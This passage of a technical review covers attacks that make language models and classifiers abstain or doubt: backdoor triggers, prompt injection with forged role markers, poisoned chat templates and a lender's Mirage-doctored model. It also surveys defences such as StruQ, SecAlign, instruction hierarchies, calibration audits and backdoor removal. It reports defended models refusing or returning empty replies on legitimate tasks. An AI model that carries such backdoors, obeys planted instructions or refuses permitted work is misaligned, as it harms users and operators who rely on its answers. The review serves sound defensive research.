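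If the trigger had no systematic effect, entropy would still rise on roughly half of the questions by chance, so the rate of 57.2 per cent on the medical questions looks weak. But chance alone might have produced a rate below half, because the other measure counted ties as failures and the published rate is the lower of the two.

The low bar for success also affects the tests of defences, which used only Mistral. The backdoor still succeeded 100 per cent of the time after further training on 2,000 clean questions, and 98 per cent after a program deleted words that looked out of place. Removing the 20 per cent of the model's weights closest to zero lowered the rate to 76.8 per cent. The defences may have helped more than these rates reflect, because the backdoor would count as successful even if a defence had shrunk its effect to almost nothing.

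This is an early result on models from 2024. Two brief searches of the preprint server arXiv found no follow-up, but one may exist.

### Confidence stated in words

Some services don't reveal token probabilities, so programmers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower that percentage without retraining the model. In one type of attack, a program substituted synonyms, added typos or deleted words in a question, looking for changes that lowered the stated confidence. The most effective attack that changed whole words lowered it by an average of 7.6 percentage points across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. But it also changed 42 per cent of the answers that had been right, and a model ought to be less confident when it has switched to a wrong answer.

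Another type of attack used a program to search for text that would lower confidence on many questions when added to the operator's instructions. One version searched for lists of words, and the other for more natural text. The table compares both with random words related to confidence. It shows falls in confidence in percentage points, and changed answers as a percentage of those that were originally right.

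| Added text | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed | Llama-3-8B: fall in confidence | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 45.2 |
| Optimised word list | 1.6 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 55.9 |
| Optimised natural text | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

On GPT-3.5, the natural text lowered confidence by several points while changing barely more right answers than random words did. In one setting, confidence fell by 16.7 points and only 5.1 per cent of the right answers changed, which was the closest the study came to making a model look unsure while its answers stayed right. The largest fall in confidence was 29.5 points, with a word list on Llama-3-8B, but every answer that had been right changed in that setting.

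Stated confidence was also a poor guide to how much information the model had. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, the average confidence changed by less than 15 points. By contrast, instructions to change how the model expresses confidence caused very large shifts. Someone who can edit the instructions may therefore not need an automated search.

The attacks changed the user's question, the operator's instructions or the worked examples in the prompt. None of them planted text in a web page for an assistant to look up, so they are little evidence of what an outsider could do that way. The defences didn't help much. Two that alter the prompt to disrupt hostile text also changed the model's stated confidence when there was no attack. Two filters missed most of the hostile prompts.

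Obadinma and Zhu didn't try to raise confidence, and they expect less room for such an attack because models already state high percentages.

### The cost of abstaining too often

An attacker may care less about the withheld answer than about what happens next. When a system abstains, it often passes the case to a person or a slower program. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, express the average cost per case as

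$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\, c_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $a$ is the share of cases on which the model abstains. Suppose the model costs 1 unit per case and a human reviewer costs 1,000. If the model abstains on 5 per cent of cases, the average cost is 51 units. If an attacker raises that to 95 per cent, it is 951. Few operators employ enough reviewers for that.

One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware. An attacker plants a backdoor in the scanner through its training data and hides the trigger in a code library that many apps use. The scanner then abstains on all those apps, and the human reviewers fall behind, which delays updates from innocent developers.

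The experiments used image classifiers with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image would alter the label. If the proof fails, the system abstains. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. In one version of the attack, Lorenz and colleagues controlled the training and required the model to keep labelling the marked images correctly. The model labelled 98.6 per cent of marked handwritten digits correctly, almost as many as a normal model.

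The certifier, however, could no longer prove most of those labels safe. When it allowed each pixel to change by 5 per cent of the brightness range, the share of marked images it could certify fell from about 95 per cent to zero. With changes of 1 per cent, it fell only from 98 to 96 per cent. A model that labels the original image correctly has some margin for error, and very small changes don't use it up. An operator who asks for a stronger guarantee therefore gives the attacker more opportunity to cause abstentions.

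The attacker needed control over training to cause the 95-point drop, although the paper's abstract appears to attribute it to poisoning 1 per cent of the data. In the poisoning experiments, the attacker added marked images with random labels. The models then classified only 9 to 31 per cent of marked digits correctly, so a system would have been right to abstain on them.

Two programs that search for backdoors missed these. They look for signs of a trigger that pushes the model towards a particular wrong label, and this trigger doesn't favour any label.

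### A lender that manufactures doubt

Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and wears them down with a long review. The lender doesn't need a hidden trigger, because it owns the model and can tell from the application form who belongs to the group it wants to avoid. If the model stays accurate, the lender can still use its predictions, and an auditor who compares accuracy between groups won't notice anything wrong.

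Rabanser and colleagues prove that such a model can always be built from an ordinary network. The lender chooses a range for one or more features, such as age and credit score. It then adds neurons that respond only when an applicant falls within all the ranges, and these neurons add fixed amounts to the scores of the possible outcomes. Raising the score of a wrong outcome lowers the model's confidence in the right one. Scores for all other applicants stay the same.

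Fine control over confidence would take many added neurons, so the researchers also developed a practical method called Mirage, which retrains the model. Outside the targeted group, it uses ordinary training. Inside the group, it trains the model towards these probabilities:

$$t_{\text{right}} = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad t_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

$C$ is the number of possible outcomes, and $\varepsilon$ is a small bias towards the right one. Suppose a lender sorts applications into "approve", "decline" and "approve a smaller loan", so $C$ is 3, and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. The right outcome then gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, and each of the others gets 0.3. The model still chooses the right outcome, but if the lender's threshold is 0.5, the software withholds it and the applicant goes to the long review.

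With only two outcomes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the lender needs a higher threshold. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the setting for the loan data in the experiments, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4.

The bias keeps the answers right. Accuracy barely moved on any of the datasets when it was included, but without it, accuracy on the targeted loan applicants fell from 93.6 to 51.3 per cent, which an ordinary audit would catch. The table shows four of the datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, and the last column gives that gap at the confidence level where Mirage places the targeted group. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are in per cent.

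| Task and targeted group | Accuracy in the group: before / after | Calibration error: before / after | Gap at the targeted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 93.6 / 93.7 | 0.9 / 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 76.3 / 76.3 | 1.1 / 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photo: white men | 61.7 / 61.8 | 6.7 / 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Type of object: willow trees | 92.0 / 92.2 | 6.6 / 18.2 | 58.5 |

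### Checking whether the doubt is real

An honest model that reports a confidence of 60 per cent should be right about 60 per cent of the time. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it is underrating itself, and an auditor can measure this without knowing why. The check that Rabanser and colleagues propose, called Confidential Guardian, runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes and sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. The average calibration error is

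$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 past loan applications, and 20 of them come from the group the lender wants to avoid. The model gives these 20 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 19 right. If no other applications fall in that confidence bin, the gap between the bin's accuracy and its confidence is 35 percentage points. But the bin holds only 2 per cent of the cases, so it adds 0.7 points to the average gap. The average can hide a large gap in a small group, which is why Confidential Guardian checks the gap in every bin.

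Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 1 to 3 per cent, because real models are never perfectly calibrated. At a limit of 3 per cent, the doctored loan and income models would both pass on average error, but the gaps of 11.4 and 9.2 points in the targeted bins would be easy to see. The two image models exceeded 3 per cent before anyone had tampered with them, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

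The lender may also try to cheat in the audit, for example by making up confidence scores. Confidential Guardian prevents this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The lender first commits to one version of the model, which it can't change afterwards without detection. It then proves that this model produced the scores and that no gap exceeds the agreed limit. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but never receives its weights.

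The proof wouldn't be enough without the calibration test, because a doctored model computes its artificially low scores correctly. Applicants also need assurance that the lender uses the audited model for them. Otherwise, the lender could submit an undoctored model to the audit and use the doctored one in its business.

The check depends heavily on the reference cases. As the researchers removed more of the targeted group from them, detection became less reliable on every dataset. With the whole group removed, only slight underconfidence remained, probably because the model had also become a little less sure about similar cases. An auditor with no records of young people seeking home improvement loans could easily clear the lender in the example. If the lender supplies the reference cases, it can leave those records out on purpose.

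A lender could also make the tampering milder by choosing a larger $\varepsilon$. At 0.8, the gap on the loan data fell from 11.4 to 4.2 points, but the targeted applicants' confidence scores overlapped much more with everyone else's. Any threshold that stopped the targeted group would therefore also stop many applicants the lender wanted.

The proof is fast for small models. It took 0.42 seconds per loan application on a laptop, so all 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour. For the age model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per photo, or about 18 days for its 4,741 reference photos. That model has roughly 25 million parameters, while even small language models have billions, so the same audit would probably be impractical for a chat assistant without much faster proofs.

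### From confidence scores to abstention tokens

The results apply most directly to systems that score an answer and withhold it if the score is too low, such as TAPS, which uses no abstention token. A threshold on [IDK] is a similar mechanism, but perhaps nobody has tested whether the same kind of training would work on it.

An attacker might need less tampering when the software abstains based on the probability of [IDK] rather than the model's confidence in its answer. To get an answer below a confidence threshold of 0.5, an attacker has to take a lot of probability away from it. But suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and [IDK] 0.02, and the software abstains when [IDK] passes 0.05. Raising [IDK] to 0.06 would make the software abstain, even though the right answer would still be by far the most likely.

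The multiple-choice experiment hints at this. Its general questions had six options, including "I don't know". If the backdoor made all six nearly equally likely, the probability of "I don't know" would rise to about 0.17 without it becoming the model's choice. Software that withholds the answer when that probability reaches 0.1 would then do so. Zeng and colleagues measured the overall spread of the probabilities but didn't test such a rule.

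An operator can already make [IDK] block more answers by lowering its threshold, but that affects every customer. Category thresholds allow finer control, but only by topic. An operator could set a different threshold for each group of customers, but an investigator might find those thresholds in its settings. Mirage-style training would hide the difference in the weights, where it is harder to find.

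The calibration check would need changes before an auditor could use it on [IDK]. Cohen and colleagues' training gives the token at most half of the target probability even when the model is badly wrong, so a probability of 0.3 for [IDK] doesn't mean a 30 per cent chance of error. The auditor would first have to measure how often the model is wrong at each [IDK] probability, then check whether one group's answers are right unusually often at the same probability. This requires the withheld drafts, which the operator may not keep. With [refuse], the software can stop the reply before the model writes a draft, so there may be no draft to check.

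## Which defences exist, and what do they cover?

Some defences keep control tokens out of untrusted text, and others train a model to ignore instructions in that text. Software can also handle a model's refusals more safely, and defenders who have the model's weights can try to remove a backdoor. Each method covers only part of the problem, and we found no test of any of them on a trained abstention token.

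### Keeping control tokens out of strangers' text

An application can usually distinguish its operator's text from text supplied by a customer or a web page. It can encode the untrusted text so that no part of it becomes a reserved id, as Zhan and colleagues' encoder does. The Hugging Face option is less complete because it misses many tool-protocol tokens. Alternatively, the application can delete the strings that would become reserved ids.

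In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the application passes its instruction and the data separately to a program called the front end. The front end deletes anything in the data that would produce a reserved token, then joins the instruction and data with reserved tokens that mark where each begins. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one string can bring the text on either side together to form another. It also deletes pairs of hash marks, which had worked fairly well as an imitation marker.

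Deleting special-token strings can damage harmless text, because many ordinary documents use pairs of hash marks for headings. Encoding the strings as ordinary text keeps every character and removes only their special status.

Either method should keep a typed [refuse] from reaching the model as a reserved id, provided the operator includes the abstention token among the protected ones. If users can write the beginning of the model's reply, that text needs the same protection. Neither method blocks ordinary words or glitch tokens.

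*Same Bytes, Different Authority* reports that an attacker can imitate a role marker by searching for ordinary tokens with similar vectors. The search succeeded on three of the four model families, so an operator also needs a model that resists such imitations.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ adds this second layer. Chen and colleagues started with models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and trained them on examples containing an instruction, the right reply and, in some cases, data. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added another instruction to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they added a fake reply and another instruction, separated by imitation markers. The right reply always answered only the original instruction. Examples without data stayed unchanged.

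Chen and colleagues gave each new reserved token the vector of a related ordinary word as a starting point, because their training was too short to teach the model a useful vector from scratch. A developer who adds [refuse] in a similarly short round of training could run into the same problem.

The tests used two models and 208 requests containing planted instructions to output a fixed phrase. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

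| Attack | Llama-7B: before / after | Mistral-7B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message with the real markers | 96 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
| Forged message with slightly altered markers | 96 / 1 | 96 / 1 |
| Text that another language model kept rewriting | 97 / 9 | 100 / 36 |
| Gradient search | 97 / 58 | 99 / 56 |

The quality of ordinary replies hardly changed. Written warnings worked much less well. When the prompt told an undefended Llama model not to obey instructions in the data, the forged message still succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Repeating the original task after the data lowered the rate to 39 per cent.

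The last two rows matter most because those attacks adapt to each request. Gradient search uses the model's weights to find helpful changes to the text and needs about 256,000 queries per request, so few outsiders could run it against a commercial service. The rewriting attack needs only about 100 queries and no weights, so its 36 per cent success rate on Mistral is more worrying in practice.

The reserved tokens mainly improved the quality of the replies. The results don't show that they caused the improvement in security. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary text as markers, with the same filter and training, the best forged message also succeeded only 1 per cent of the time.

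### Preferring the right answer

StruQ shows the model only the reply it should give. *SecAlign* (2024) also shows it the reply it should avoid, which is the one that obeys the planted instruction. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{good}})} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{bad}})}\right]\right)$$

$\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training. $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the bracket rises to 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.

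In the original experiments, this cut the success rate of automated searches to less than a quarter of the rate against StruQ. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* re-tested both methods in 2025 and found less protection. Gradient search scored above 0.80 against StruQ on two sets of tasks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one, where 1 means that every attack succeeded. Attacks designed around each defence scored higher. The re-test used more varied tasks and planted instructions, so the earlier results probably depended partly on a narrow choice of examples.

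SecAlign also had a side effect that resembles forced abstention. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and found that the model completed only 6.2 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without any attack, down from 59.8 per cent. SecAlign's training always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. In an example from a version with the same flaw, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

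Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data instead. It also uses the model's own earlier replies as training examples, so it doesn't have to learn another model's style. The new version completed 84.5 per cent of the tasks. The researchers can't fully explain why it did better than the original model, and the improvement didn't occur in the other models they tested.

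With the Meta-SecAlign defence, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent for the newer Qwen3.6-27B, which completed nearly as many tasks as before. In a separate test, gradient search still succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time against the defended Llama model. The Meta-SecAlign paper therefore states that prompt injection remains unsolved.

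The method also assumes that untrusted text can't break out of its message. Many open models' tokenizers don't guarantee this by default, so an operator has to fix the encoding before relying on the training.

### Marking every token as data

A marker shows only where a block of data begins or ends, and the model has to work out which words belong to it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark each token instead. The software takes the values in a data token's vector two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

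$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

The same word therefore has one vector in an instruction and another in data, so the model can distinguish the two uses starting at its first layer. The method adds no weights, but the model needs further training to use the difference.

Zverev and colleagues trained six models this way on ordinary examples without any attacks, and compared them with models that had markers and a written explanation of which part was data. On four tests with instructions planted in the data, average attack success rates fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, 15.3 to 8.8, 45.6 to 28.1 and 45 to 36. Not every model improved on every test. On the last one, for example, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent.

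In a test of the cause, the model followed planted instructions almost twice as often when only those instructions had their normal vectors restored, so the rotation itself evidently provides some protection. But the main tests used fixed attacks in single exchanges, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts.

If [refuse] in a web page were tokenized as a reserved id, ASIDE would rotate its vector too, and the model might not associate it with the token that opens its own refusals, though this is only a guess. On Llama-3.1, forged markers still worked when their vectors were replaced with those of the nearest ordinary tokens, so changing a token's vector doesn't necessarily make it harmless.

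### Ranking the sources of instructions

StruQ, SecAlign and ASIDE separate instructions from data, but legitimate instructions may come from several sources. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources by priority. OpenAI's version puts the system message first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule in terms of allowed replies. If $B_{i-1}$ is the set of replies that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and $C_i$ is the set that the next instruction allows, then

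$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. Suppose a pharmacy tells its assistant never to name a dose that isn't in the leaflet, and a supplement seller's web page contains an instruction to recommend a dose larger than any the leaflet lists. No reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the page's instruction.

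It is less clear that the rule prevents forced abstention. Suppose the pharmacy merely allows its assistant to say that it doesn't know. A planted instruction to say so doesn't conflict with that permission, so a literal reading of the rule would let the assistant follow it, unless the customer's question counts as an instruction to answer. An operator could state that retrieved text must never decide whether the assistant answers, but this would need testing.

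Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a short program could grade, such as an instruction to keep a PIN secret. During training, another model kept writing new attacks against it. They then paid 127 people to attack both the original and trained models. The shared bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original model and 11.7 per cent with the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one.

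A second copy of the model that checked every reply lowered the attack success rate to 7.1 per cent. But the researchers counted an attack as failed whenever the checker objected, and the figure doesn't show how many good replies the checker would block. An attacking model that learned from its own successes kept improving against the trained model, though more slowly when the checker was present.

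Newer work extends the training but keeps the basic idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) pairs text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected replies. These tasks have exact answers, so they probably teach a model little about when to admit ignorance.

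None of this training covers a document that misleads a model without instructing it. The documents that jammed retrieval systems in Shafran and colleagues' main experiments contained no command for a model to ignore. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) also points out that StruQ, SecAlign and instruction hierarchies protect the current prompt or the ranking of its instructions, but include no lasting description of what the operator deployed the agent to do. For a malware scanner, such a description could require a verdict, so that a missing verdict would count as a failure.

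### Refusals that look like successful replies

Application software can limit the damage from a model's refusal, whatever its cause. But it first has to detect the refusal, and ordinary error monitoring may miss it.

Web services attach a status code to every response, with 200 meaning that the request succeeded and codes starting with 4 or 5 signalling an error. As of November 2026, Anthropic's guide warned that a refusal by its streaming classifiers arrives with code 200, because the service processed the request and returned a response. If a scanner checks 500 packages and Claude refuses 20 of them, a chart of error codes can therefore show no errors. In batch jobs, the service also labels a refused request "succeeded".

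Programmers have to read the stop reason in each response and count refusals separately. In Anthropic's service for managed agents, a refusal can have the same stop reason as a normal finish, so software also has to check a field with details about the stop. When the model itself declines in ordinary sentences, neither field identifies a refusal, so the software has to examine the text.

The guide advises programmers to reset the conversation and retry the request on another model, since the same model will usually refuse again. The second model should preferably have different filters, because several other models in JFrog's tests read the malware that Claude refused. The operator should also test how well the second model detects malware, because an attacker who can force a refusal can in effect choose which model does the scan.

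A scanner should record a refusal as an unfinished check rather than as "no malware found", because the scanner may not have reached any malicious code. The installation should wait until another model, a conventional scanner or a person completes the check.

The same rule helps with vague replies and runs that stop early. The software can list the required checks before the model reads the file and accept the result only if each check has a clear verdict. This prevents a missing verdict from counting as a pass, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

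If cases wait after a refusal, a saboteur can use refusals to delay legitimate work. An operator can limit how many unfinished checks one supplier may create and keep that supplier's cases from delaying everyone else's.

### Finding and removing backdoors

A planted trigger can make a model decline without any suspicious instruction in the input. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to detect such triggers from the model's internal activity. They trained a classifier on one jailbreak backdoor and then used it, unchanged, on other backdoors, including one that caused refusals.

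AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen request with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The classifier's average AUROCs for six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. These figures don't specify a false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which the operator raises an alarm.

Even a detector with a score of 0.8 would be hard to use on its own. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 30 per cent of normal ones, which is roughly in this range. If 10 of 100,000 requests contain a trigger, it will catch 7 and raise about 30,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged request would force far more abstentions than the backdoor does. The detector could still help an investigator decide which requests to examine first.

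The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need the model's weights, a clean version of the model for comparison, and a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features. A company that uses a model only through a commercial interface usually has none of these.

Defenders can remove a backdoor without first proving that it exists. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added two backdoors of their own to a suspect model. Their training drew the internal activity for both triggers together, and in their experiments the activity for the attacker's unknown trigger moved to the same region. The unknown trigger then tended to produce the defenders' planted reply. In a second stage, they trained the model to answer normally when their own triggers appeared, which also disabled most of the original backdoor.

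The table shows average attack success rates for three kinds of trigger in a task that classified the sentiment of short texts, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After training on clean examples | After Lin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 |

Average accuracy on clean inputs didn't fall for any of the models. The defender needs the weights and clean training data, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The sentiment results don't show how well the method would remove a refusal backdoor, which may overlap with the model's ordinary refusals. After treatment, a developer should test whether the model still declines harmful and unanswerable questions.

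An older method, from *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), combines the suspicious model with another trained on a small amount of clean data. It was tested on old models such as GPT-J and Llama 2, where it reduced attack success by up to 98 per cent, with accuracy on clean data above 90 per cent.

Their method can also add contradictory evidence to the prompt to challenge what the backdoor taught the model. That might be a poor choice for a system that should answer or abstain based on evidence. In Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues' study, planted documents that made a question look disputed caused vague answers, and this defence could do the same.

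### Checking the chat template

The automatic checks that Wang and colleagues tried mostly missed the hidden instructions in their chat templates, and scanning the weights wouldn't help either.

A simple manual check should work better against their particular attack. Their template added the hidden instruction to the system message every time, even though the instruction told the model to act only when it found a trigger. An operator could therefore run a harmless test conversation through the template, without the trigger, and look for instructions they didn't write in the full text it produces.

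Templates can also contain conditions, so passing one test doesn't show that the whole file is safe. The operator should compare the file with the original developer's version, review every difference and store a fingerprint of the approved copy, so that software can detect later changes.

This check may matter more for models trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. Wang and colleagues put their instruction in the system message because it worked better there than in the user's message. A model that has learned to rank the system message above everything else might follow an instruction planted there even more reliably.

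### Protection in one direction can weaken the other

A defence that makes a model more likely to decline makes it harder for attackers to suppress abstention but easier for them to force it. Guo and colleagues' training shows how large this effect can be. Some of their tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that wasn't confidential, and the model failed those tasks if it refused.

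Without those tasks, the model resisted attacks slightly better, averaging 95.7 per cent instead of 94.1. But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have chosen the model that was worse for most users.

More refusals don't always make a model more secure. In one StruQ experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to reject any request with unfamiliar markers. The model began to reject clean requests, and the success rate of the strongest attack in that comparison rose from 41 to 70 per cent.

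Adding separate checks can cause the same problem. If three independent filters each block 2 per cent of legitimate requests, together they block almost 6 per cent. Each filter also gives attackers another way to cause a false alarm.

Lowering the threshold for [IDK] or [refuse] involves the same trade-off. An operator can reduce the harm from forced abstentions by improving what happens after the model abstains. If a second model or a pharmacist can answer quickly, a forced abstention causes a short delay, and the operator can set a more cautious threshold. If the customer gets no answer, the same threshold may do more harm than good. An operator should therefore test a new defence against attacks that try to force abstention as well as those that try to suppress it.

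This table matches each attacker's position with the most relevant defence. The evidence comes from ordinary models, harm tokens or classifiers, and no one has tested whether it applies to abstention tokens.

| Attacker's position | Defence | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types or plants control tokens | Separate encoding or a filter | Reserved ids added 39 to 66 points to attack success on three of four model families | Ordinary words and imitation markers still work |
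| Plants instructions in a page or file | Training to ignore instructions in data | Attacks on Qwen3.6-27B fell from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent on AgentDojo | Adaptive attacks, and documents that mislead without giving instructions |
| Plants text that triggers a safety filter | A separate refusal signal, and a retry on another model | Several other models read the malware that Claude refused | Delays, extra cost and vague replies |
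| Writes the start of the reply or changes token scores | Restricted controls, and monitoring of the token's probability | The red flag token was nearly perfect against prefilling | Attacks aimed at lowering the token's probability |
| Controls training data or publishes altered weights | Backdoor detection and removal | Lin and colleagues' method left an average attack success rate of 4.4 per cent | Refusal backdoors, and models whose weights the defender can't access |
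| Publishes an altered chat template | Comparison with the original, and a review of the full prompt | Automatic checks missed most altered templates | No measured detection rate for manual review |
| Operates the system | An outside calibration audit with a cryptographic proof | The audit exposed artificial doubt in small classifiers | Missing reference cases, and the cost for large language models |
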